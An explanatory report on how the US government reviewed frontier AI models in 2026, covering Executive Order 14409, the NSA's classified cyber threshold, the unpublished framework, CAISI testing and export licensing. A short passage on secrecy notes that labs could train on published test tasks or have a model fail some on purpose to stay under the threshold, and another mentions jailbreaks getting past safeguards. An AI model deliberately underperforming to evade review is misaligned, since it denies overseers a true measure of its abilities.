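# US government review of new frontier AI models and how far labs can know the rules in advance

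## What changed in 2026 and who decides

In 2026 the United States government began to intervene in the release of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Federal agencies had already tested such models under agreements with individual companies. In June the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, had already launched. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of another model. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models before release, but did not publish it.

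A company that plans to launch a model next spring can learn some of how the government will review it from public documents. But much of the process is described only in documents that selected companies have seen, or depends on decisions that officials have not made yet.

### Frontier models and cyber capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. A general-purpose model can write prose, program a computer and answer questions in many fields. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats the frontier as a benchmark that moves as models improve. A rule for frontier models therefore covers a different set of models each year. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia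 and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

These companies, often called labs, keep releasing new generations of models, sometimes in several versions. Anthropic showed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June it had launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, soon after releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber. At that pace, a month of government review takes up much of the time between releases.

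The government got involved because of AI models' skill at hacking. All large programs contain flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first can either repair it or use it to break in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find very complicated flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws. This ability is useful to both a hospital's security team and a criminal gang, so who benefits depends on who gets access first. If defenders get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they have a chance to patch the flaws it finds.

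That reasoning shaped Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2. The order focuses on cyber capability and defines a covered frontier model as one that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to be above a classified threshold of that capability. Trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get access to a covered model before the general public does.

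### The events in order

Officials reportedly considered making the order's reviews mandatory but dropped the idea (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*). A draft gave the government 90 days with each model, while the signed order gives it up to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). Trump said he worried that regulation would make the country lose its lead over China.

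- May 5: The administration announced voluntary agreements with several developers for testing before release, by the account of the consultancy EY.
- May 21: Trump called off the planned signing of the order, objecting to "certain aspects of it".
- June 2: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- June 12: The Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline.
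- June 26: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.
- June 30: The government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models.
- July 8: Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- August 3: A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete.
- September 25: Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Washington wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers did.
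- September 29: Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety.
- October 13: The framework was still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted.

No report of its publication had followed by early December.

The September accord is separate from the framework and so far changes very little for a lab planning a release. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, as Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement and gives no government agency access to a model or a say over its release date. It does mention that laws or regulations might eventually follow,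 which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read as keeping a tougher federal regime possible.

### Who does what

The White House runs the process and controls what outsiders learn about it. Its officials took comments on a draft framework from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then briefed a wider group of companies on August 4. Companies that weren't invited to the briefing did not learn the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the framework might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

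The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Its director advises on the design of the framework, acting for the White House chief of staff, and on whether a particular model is covered. The director of the NSA, the military's agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides whether a model is covered. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director and several others, but none of them has a veto. The order gives no one the power to approve or refuse a covered model's release.

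The NSA designs the tests and the framework with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that protects federal networks.

The Commerce Department is involved through two bodies with very different powers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models together with their developers and is the government party to the May 5 agreements. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency without a licensing role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes similar earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for making the test results public, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

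The other body is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. BIS can require a company to get a license before it sends a named item abroad. It can do this without first publishing a general rule, by notifying that company individually in an "is informed" letter. Export controls can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export (a "deemed export").

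The executive order gives no task to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It mentions the Commerce secretary only as someone to consult, through the head of the standards institute. Yet the summer's only legally binding restriction came from the department's export-control side, ten days after Trump signed the order. A lab that read only the order would not have learned that BIS could stop its launch.

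There may be no single official who can give final approval. The reviewers come from various parts of the administration, according to people interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the order does not require BIS to accept a favorable answer from the NSA.

### Testing, requests, licenses and bans

News reports use "review", "approval", "restriction" and "ban" loosely for four different things the government did in 2026. These leave a company in very different legal positions.

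In voluntary testing, a developer agrees to let the government examine a model. The CAISI agreements work this way, and so does the framework as written. A developer can decline without breaking the law. If it takes part, it can still release the model when it likes, whatever the testers find, unless the agreement or some other law restricts the release.

An informal request goes further, because officials ask for a particular outcome, such as a later release date or a smaller group of users. It still has no legal force. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed such a request, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced it as "bad news". The September request to let American reviewers see models before British ones seems to be another example. A company can refuse, but it has to guess what will happen if it does. A court would also have very little to examine, because there is no formal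 decision.

A license requirement bars a company from doing something until an agency grants permission. Export controls take this form, and violating them can bring penalties. Such a requirement can also affect people it does not cover. If a rule restricts access by foreign nationals, a provider that cannot tell which users are foreign nationals may have to block everyone, including Americans.

A ban forbids an activity without offering a license for it. Nothing in the timeline above was a ban in this strict sense, though a license that is never granted has much the same effect on the applicant.

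The June 12 action shows how easily the terms are confused. The Brennan Center called it a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service wrote of the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access". The Center for American Progress wrote of export controls that removed the public's access. Each phrase describes part of what happened, but only "export controls" identifies the kind of law involved, and therefore what Anthropic could apply for or challenge.

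The think tank argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It says the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every later lab, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks afterwards was voluntary only in name. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, likewise described OpenAI as acting under pressure. The timing fits, and OpenAI very likely noticed what happened to its rival, but it is an inference that this was why it agreed. OpenAI's announcement mentions a request and no threat. Anthropic was also an unusual target, since it had been fighting the Defense Department in court for months over a separate attempt to label it a supply chain risk. The government might treat a company it likes better more gently, which would make a lab's prospects harder to predict.

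The think tank also sees a "stark contradiction" between the June 12 controls and the order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. This is weaker as a legal argument than it looks, because the disclaimer only limits how one section of the order may be read, and a later section leaves agencies' existing powers untouched. But it is fair to say that the controls contradicted what a company would have expected after reading the order on June 2.

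### Five questions for judging the rules

A lab may know some of the rules in advance but not others. For example, it may know exactly how long a review lasts but have no idea what the reviewers want. A rule counts as knowable here if a lab could write it into its release plan before approaching the government and have good reason to rely on it.

A published rule meets that standard best. A private briefing may meet it for the companies that attend, but newcomers and investors learn nothing from it. A few past decisions help only a little. Case-by-case decisions, which officials make about a single model or company without a published rule that fixes the outcome, are the hardest to know in advance.

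1. Which models are covered? Labs need this answer earliest, while a model is still in development. The NSA's threshold is classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

2. What test must they pass? The order provides for a classified benchmark that decides which models enter the review. It sets no result that would let a model out again. Crossing the threshold and failing a safety test are separate things, and only the threshold appears in the order.

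3. How long does review take? The familiar figure is 30 days, and many reports count them back from the public launch. In the order they run up to the release to other trusted partners. The order fixes no length for the time those partners then have the model to themselves, so the wait before a public launch could be longer than a month.

4. What can the government do if it is dissatisfied? The order contains no penalty for releasing a model over the reviewers' objections. Officials could ask for changes or delay, or turn to a power that exists outside the order, as Commerce did in June.

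5. How can a lab contest the result? The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and it sets up no appeal. A lab facing a license requirement can at least apply for the license and dispute the agency's authority. A lab facing a request can negotiate, or refuse and wait to see what happens.

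## How to tell whether a new model is covered

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is the only public text a lab can consult to find out whether the government will treat its next model as a covered frontier model. The section, which fills less than a page of the Federal Register, is fairly clear about who decides and what follows from the decision, but it doesn't give the threshold the decision depends on.

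### What section 3 provides

The process starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks that testers give to different models to compare their scores. Section 3 gave the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The tasks might include finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated company network, but the order doesn't describe them. Cyber capability is the only danger it mentions, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition if it were bad at hacking.

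The same officials then choose the threshold. The order allows them to use a single score, several separate minimums, or experts' judgment of many results.

The order's next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, those words refer only to the choice of threshold. The usual reading also includes deciding whether each model is covered, and without that reading the order would name nobody to decide. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the standards institute. This matters to labs because civilian regulators usually publish their criteria and explain their decisions, while intelligence agencies usually do neither.

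Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

All of this is optional for the developer. If a lab never asks whether its model is covered, the order doesn't stop the NSA from running its benchmark after launch, when anyone can buy access. The director could then find that the model is above the threshold, though the order attaches no penalty to that finding.

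Coverage might also bring a lab some business, because a separate section directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate".

Section 3 ends with the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration gave up very little with this clause, because it could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, the order invokes none, and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. If that is right, the clause only restates an existing limit.

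### The 90-day draft

The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the May signing when Trump called it off, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22.

The biggest change from the draft order was to the review window. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft asked developers to submit covered models up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their launches, and the signed order shortened the window to 30 days.

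The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. If that account is exact, the draft's 90 days included any time that trusted partners had exclusive access to the model, and the signed order's 30 days do not. If partners got 60 days, a lab would wait as long as under the draft. The rest of the text barely changed, so industry's objections seem to have shortened the review without making it easier to tell which models need one.

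### The seven-page framework

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page Word document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Those details come from an index the government produced in a lawsuit.

Accounts differ on who saw the document at the White House on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), from a Chinese business outlet, adds Google and puts the total at more than ten. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.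 These accounts might all be true, because *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) refers to several staff-level meetings that day.

Attending may not have helped much. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, for the Daily Signal, that some participants felt officials gave them little guidance on how the framework would work. Others thought this was because the framework will change as the technology does. Forlini could not find out whether the text was final, although a White House official had called it complete the day before.

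Outsiders know the coverage criteria from people briefed on those meetings, who told Axios that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Nolan heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing.

This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which has one condition, cyber capability above the threshold, while the reported framework has three. "National security risk" may simply mean a score above the threshold. Or a model may have to meet all three conditions, in which case it could cross the NSA's threshold and still escape review because better models exist. The phrase could also cover dangers other than hacking, so a lab with a strong biology model and mediocre hacking scores can't tell whether its model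 is covered.

Coverage reportedly brings security duties too. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". The reported wording doesn't specify whose employees, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own. If he is right, the limit would be a real burden on labs, which use unreleased models in their own work.

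### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Closed models stay on servers the developer controls.

The order refers only to "an AI model", without distinguishing open models from closed ones. The exclusion of open models comes from the framework, so officials could presumably remove it without a new order, and they may well do so. Mitchell reported that officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending coverage to open-weight models. A lab that plans to publish the weights of a powerful model next year cannot count on the exemption lasting.

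The exemption still has an odd gap before release. The framework reportedly contains a sentence ruling out any reading that would restrict open models "once they've been released". But a review can only make a difference before release, while the developer alone has the weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. On security grounds alone, the case for early review is stronger for open models than for closed ones.

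Exempting some open models makes practical sense because many of the best are Chinese, and a voluntary program has little to offer a Chinese lab. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Hoefer expects the government to deal with those models through rules on access and procurement. But this doesn't explain the exemption for American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, which do care about their standing in Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration exempts open models because it fears a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition.

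The exemption spares developers of open models a review, which helps companies that are trying to catch up. But some of these developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they aren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. So far this preference is only a worry, and customers may have no way to tell which models the government has reviewed, because the order doesn't provide for a certificate or a public list.

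### The requests to publish it

On August 3, the day before the meetings, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions, pressing it to explain the rules (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards determine whether a model is risky enough to restrict, and which officials apply them. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could submit its own technical evidence. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

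On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis. It sued four agencies on September 1. Its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026), describes the framework as one that officials apply "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

A week later, 28 organizations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to the president. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. The group was led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which posted the text. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

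None of this had worked by early December. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

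Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld the framework under three of the Act's exemptions: Exemption 1, for classified information; Exemption 3, for information that another statute keeps secret; and Exemption 5, for privileged material such as internal deliberations. By using Exemption 1, the government is treating at least part of the framework as classified, although the order uses that word only for the benchmarking process. Exemption 5 is a strange fit for a finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records," and a judge may agree.

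Officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests while agencies carry out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those reports could have helped a lab guess how the government would compare its model with others.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the changing nature of the document.

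Security is a good reason to keep the test itself secret. If the NSA published its tasks and threshold, a criminal group could see which hacking skills the government worries about most and look for a public model that scored just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service would learn what the NSA can measure and what it misses. Labs could also cheat by training a model on the published tasks until it looked better than it was, or by having it fail a few on purpose to stay under the threshold.

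Critics mostly accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." That seems right, because an attacker gains nothing from learning whether open models are exempt, whether a minor update needs a new review or how many days the NSA takes to answer. Labs need these details to plan releases, and the White House could publish them without revealing any test questions.

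The threshold itself is hard to publish in a useful form. If officials published a number but kept the scale secret, the number would be almost useless to attackers, but also to a lab, which would have to take the test to know where its model stood. A public threshold has to use something companies can measure themselves, such as computing power, which California's frontier AI law uses. For a cyber threshold, a lab can realistically hope for no more than a private answer about its own model, which the order permits officials to share.

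Frequent change is a much weaker reason for not publishing the document. Agencies often amend published rules, and a date on each version would show companies which one applied. If this document changes often, a company that heard a summary on August 4 may already be planning around an old version.

### Does secrecy favor the large labs?

In its letter, the coalition also complains that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them. Stan (2026) develops this point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

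A company that has read the seven pages would be better able to plan. It could prepare a secure environment, decide which version to submit and schedule time for the review. A newcomer would learn what the government wants only when it first makes contact, perhaps weeks before a launch it has already promised to customers.

Most small labs don't need to know the rules. People briefed on the framework expect it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and the labs it does cover have to accept the delay. Secrecy starts to hurt a small lab when it gets close to the frontier, so the problem is narrower than critics suggest, but it arises just when the lab might become a serious competitor.

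The best evidence for the complaint is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent edits with their comments on the draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. A White House official said "many more" companies were involved, but there's no public sign that a small lab got to change the text.

Secrecy could also hurt large labs. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. If the threshold stays secret, neither company could show that the NSA had applied it differently to each.

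### Fixed and relative thresholds

Whether every new generation faces review depends mostly on how the NSA designs the threshold. Some invented numbers show why.

Suppose one lab's successive flagships (its most capable models) score 60, 75 and 90 on the benchmark. If the threshold is fixed at 70, the rule doesn't cover the first flagship but covers every later one, for as long as models keep improving. It would eventually cover cheap models too, because labs usually learn to fit an old flagship's abilities into a smaller product. Within a year or two, a budget model might score 78, and the government would then be reviewing a model weaker than ones the public had been using for some time.

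The alternative is to measure each model against those already available, on the reasoning that a new model adds little danger if people can already get one equally good at hacking. Suppose the rule covers only models that score at least 10 points above the best available model, and that the best model before the first flagship scored 55.

| Model, in order of release | Invented score | Fixed threshold of 70 | At least 10 points above the best available |
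|---|---|---|---|
| First flagship | 60 | Not covered | Not covered (5 above) |
| Second flagship | 75 | Covered | Covered (15 above) |
| Third flagship | 90 | Covered | Covered (15 above) |
| Rival's flagship, a month later | 92 | Covered | Not covered (2 above) |
| Budget model, a year later | 78 | Covered | Not covered (14 below) |

The fixed threshold covers four of the five models and the relative one covers two, but the relative threshold is much harder to plan around. If the rival had launched first, the rule would have covered its model and exempted the third flagship, even though neither model had changed. To plan, each lab would need to know the other's launch date, which labs guard closely, and both would have a reason to launch second. Similarly, if a Chinese lab published an open-weight model that scored 85, the third flagship would be only 5 points ahead and would no longer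 need a review.

Officials would also have to decide what "available" means. A model that only trusted partners can use is available to some hospitals and banks but not to criminals, so it probably shouldn't count. A model that the government has taken offline raises the same problem.

A relative rule could also cover more models. "State-of-the-art" usually means level with the best, which doesn't require being far ahead of it. A rule that covers any model within 5 points of the best available, or above it, would include all four flagships in the table, including the rival's, and leave out only the budget model. The leading labs would then face review with every generation, however small the improvement.

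The reported definition sounds closest to this last version, perhaps with a minimum level of danger added. This is a guess based on one undefined phrase, and the order itself is consistent with any of the designs. The order requires officials to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, which suggests that they can revise it. For example, they could raise a fixed threshold from 70 to 85 if too many ordinary products crossed it. A lab training a model that will score 80 would then find that the model was covered before the change but not after it.

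OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should therefore assume that the government will want to review their next flagships. A flagship would avoid review only if the threshold requires a large jump over existing models, or if officials raise the threshold faster than models improve. It is harder to predict whether budget models and models from labs a few months behind the leaders will be covered, because that depends on which of the three designs the government uses.

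### Updates and fine-tuned versions

The order does not mention point updates or fine-tuning, though labs release far more updates than new generations of models. A point update, such as a move from version 5.1 to 5.2, may bring a modest improvement or only fix a few faults. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it better at security work.

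The wording suggests that both new models and updates count, because the benchmark measures what a model can do, regardless of its name. If the threshold is 70 and a model scores 75, an update that scores 76 is also above it. Read literally, the wording would allow a new review of up to 30 days for each small improvement. Probably nobody wants this, including the NSA's testers, and a sensible rule would exempt updates that add little capability. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework contains such a rule.

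Fine-tuning creates the opposite risk. A model that scores 66 needs no review, but a version trained on a large collection of software flaws might score 72 and need one. Smaller models can also attract government interest. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini reported. Google did so voluntarily and before the framework existed, so this doesn't establish that such models are covered. Coverage is harder to determine when a customer does the fine-tuning, because the order is written for developers and it is unclear whether a bank that adapts a model for its own security team becomes one.

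Whether a model is covered may also depend on its safeguards, the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests. Labs often sell models with safeguards, and the same model may score far higher on a hacking test without them. The order refers to capabilities, which suggests testing with the safeguards off. But officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible, which suggests they are interested in the product customers will use. If the NSA tests with safeguards on, a lab could bring a model below the threshold by strengthening them, and a later jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) might push it back above.

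The senators raised part of this problem when they asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable weakness, and a capability that is too dangerous in itself. Until there is a public answer, a lab about to ship an update to a covered model can only ask the NSA whether the update counts.

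## Getting an answer before release and setting a date

Besides the NSA, a lab can ask CAISI or BIS about an unreleased model. CAISI can test it, and BIS can classify it under the export rules, comment on a planned sale or consider a license application. Of these options, only a license gives a company legal permission to do something, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deadlines below are in calendar days. They come from *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the export regulations, as it stood in March 2026.

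| Channel | Who answers | Official deadline | Does the answer bind the government? | Does it carry over to the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | CAISI | None announced | No | The agreement does, but the test result does not |
| Early access under the framework | The NSA director, on coverage | None in the order for an answer on coverage; government access lasts up to 30 days | No | The order does not provide for it |
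| Commodity classification | BIS | 14 days | It settles the item's category, but BIS can still add a license requirement | No |
| Advisory opinion | BIS | 30 days | No | No |
| License application | BIS, with other departments | 90 days, not counting pauses | It permits the exports it describes until BIS revokes it | No |

### What voluntary testing gives a lab

CAISI is the easiest office to approach. The Commerce secretary has made it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement covers the May 5 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported.

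By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A lab therefore gets a serious outside evaluation of its model and may learn what worries the government's testers. But NIST announced no deadline for results, no passing score and no commitment about what happens after a good result. A company that has signed an agreement may know more from its text.

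CAISI also can't tell a lab whether its model is covered. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the coverage benchmark is classified. (The page uses CAISI's new official name. In September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported.)

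Labs without an agreement can still learn something about CAISI's methods. NIST has posted CAISI's findings on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

Giving the government early access under the framework is the only way a lab can get an official answer on whether its model is covered. The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes that access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. A lab will want those requirements in writing before it hands over a valuable model, and the time to negotiate them is well before the model is finished.

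The framework may fill in some of the missing dates. In early July, officials were discussing voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### Passing a test is not a promise

Passing a voluntary test doesn't protect a lab from a later BIS order. The executive order doesn't change BIS's powers, so BIS doesn't need a bad test result or a finding that the model is covered before it sends an "is informed" letter. Even if the NSA told a lab in January that its model was below the threshold, BIS could restrict the model in March.

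The events of June fit this reading. Anthropic had had a testing agreement for almost two years when the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, restricted its models. In the week Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). Three weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

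Testing could make an order more likely. The Department of Commerce expects CAISI to collaborate with its other bureaus, including BIS, so an alarming result might reach the officials who can act on it. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

On balance, labs near the frontier have good reasons to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out may have a harder time winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Objections are also much easier to deal with before release, while engineers can still change the model, than the week after launch.

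### Asking BIS for a classification or an opinion

A company can ask BIS to classify an item under the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of controlled goods, software and technology. If no entry describes the item, BIS labels it EAR99, and exporters can usually ship it without a license. The company must propose a classification and attach technical specifications. One request can cover up to six items, so a lab could include a flagship model and several smaller versions.

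The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on these requests include a special provision for AI models. A developer can ask the bureau to confirm that a model falls outside entry 4E091, which covers the weights of some advanced models, because its training used little enough computing power. The bureau judges this against the computing power needed to match the best published model. The provision could help a company that trails the best open-weight models, but it is little use to a lab whose new flagship took far more computing power than any of them.

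The provision is also left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of controls on chips and models introduced in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the decision not to enforce that rule and the plan to rescind it among the year's achievements. A favorable answer would therefore free a model from a control that BIS already wasn't enforcing.

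A classification also does not protect a lab from an "is informed" letter, which can restrict a model without changing the published list. BIS could classify a model as EAR99 and restrict it two months later without contradicting itself.

An advisory opinion comes closer to what a lab wants to know. BIS will advise whether a particular transaction needs a license and whether it would probably grant one. But under its rules, these responses "do not bind BIS to issuing a license in the future", and the applicant must supply all available information about the parties and the intended use. A manufacturer sending one machine to one factory can describe its customer in that detail, but a lab about to open a model to millions of strangers can't. The lab could ask about a narrower case, such as access for a named bank in London, and treat the answer as a hint about how BIS would treat other customers.

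Both kinds of answer cover only the item or transaction in the request, so a new model needs a new request. If the next model is similar and the rules haven't changed, the lab can reason from the old answer at its own risk.

It is hard to check whether BIS meets these deadlines because its annual report gives average processing times for licenses but not for classifications or opinions. The 14 and 30 days are only the official figures, so a cautious lab should allow more time.

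### How long a license takes

A lab can't get an export license just in case the law later requires one. If the law doesn't currently require a license, BIS returns the application and says so in writing, normally within nine days of registering it. This may be the fastest way to get a written answer under the export regulations, but the answer only covers the law as it stands on the day BIS sends it.

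Once a license requirement exists, BIS has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. That limit is the sum of the steps in a fully disputed case:

- BIS has 9 days to check the application and refer it to other departments.
- Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial.
- If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee has 14 days to decide.
- A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a higher committee, which has 11 days to rule.
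- A second appeal, to a board chaired by the Commerce secretary, takes another 5 and 11 days.
- A department that still objects has 5 days to take the case to the president, for whom the regulation sets no deadline.

The 90-day clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, and usually while officials check a foreign recipient or seek assurances from another government. A case can therefore take much longer than 90 days without breaking the limit. If another department misses its 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection, but if BIS is late, the applicant still has no license.

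BIS reported that reviews took an average of 62 days in 2025, across about 30,500 applications, and 60 days in 2024. It called the 2025 average expeditious, given that a government shutdown had slowed reviews for 43 days. The average was 38 days in 2023.

Exporters report much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the think tank CSIS, found that reviews averaged more than 180 days for 56% of firms and fell within the 90-day limit on average for only 22%. Respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports, and some had hired law firms just to find out where their applications stood. In a US-China Business Council survey (2026), only 30% of companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a moderate or great extent. Some companies had applications pending for one to two years.

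These surveys probably exaggerate the typical wait. CSIS had 31 usable responses, about two thirds of them from the chip industry, and reached the firms through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing. China was a primary market for 77% of the firms, and licenses for China seem to be the slowest. But the official average probably understates the wait, because it presumably leaves out undecided applications. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. Chip licenses for allies such as Canada and Japan may be a fairer guide. These took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

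A license application for an AI model could take longer than one for a chip, because licensing officers have no routine for it, or much less time, because senior officials would be watching. The government lifted the June restriction on Anthropic's models after 18 days. BIS has also accepted requests for priority when an export is urgently needed to protect national security or the safety of life and property, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). This might cover a hospital that needs a model to repair its network, but is unlikely to cover a product launch.

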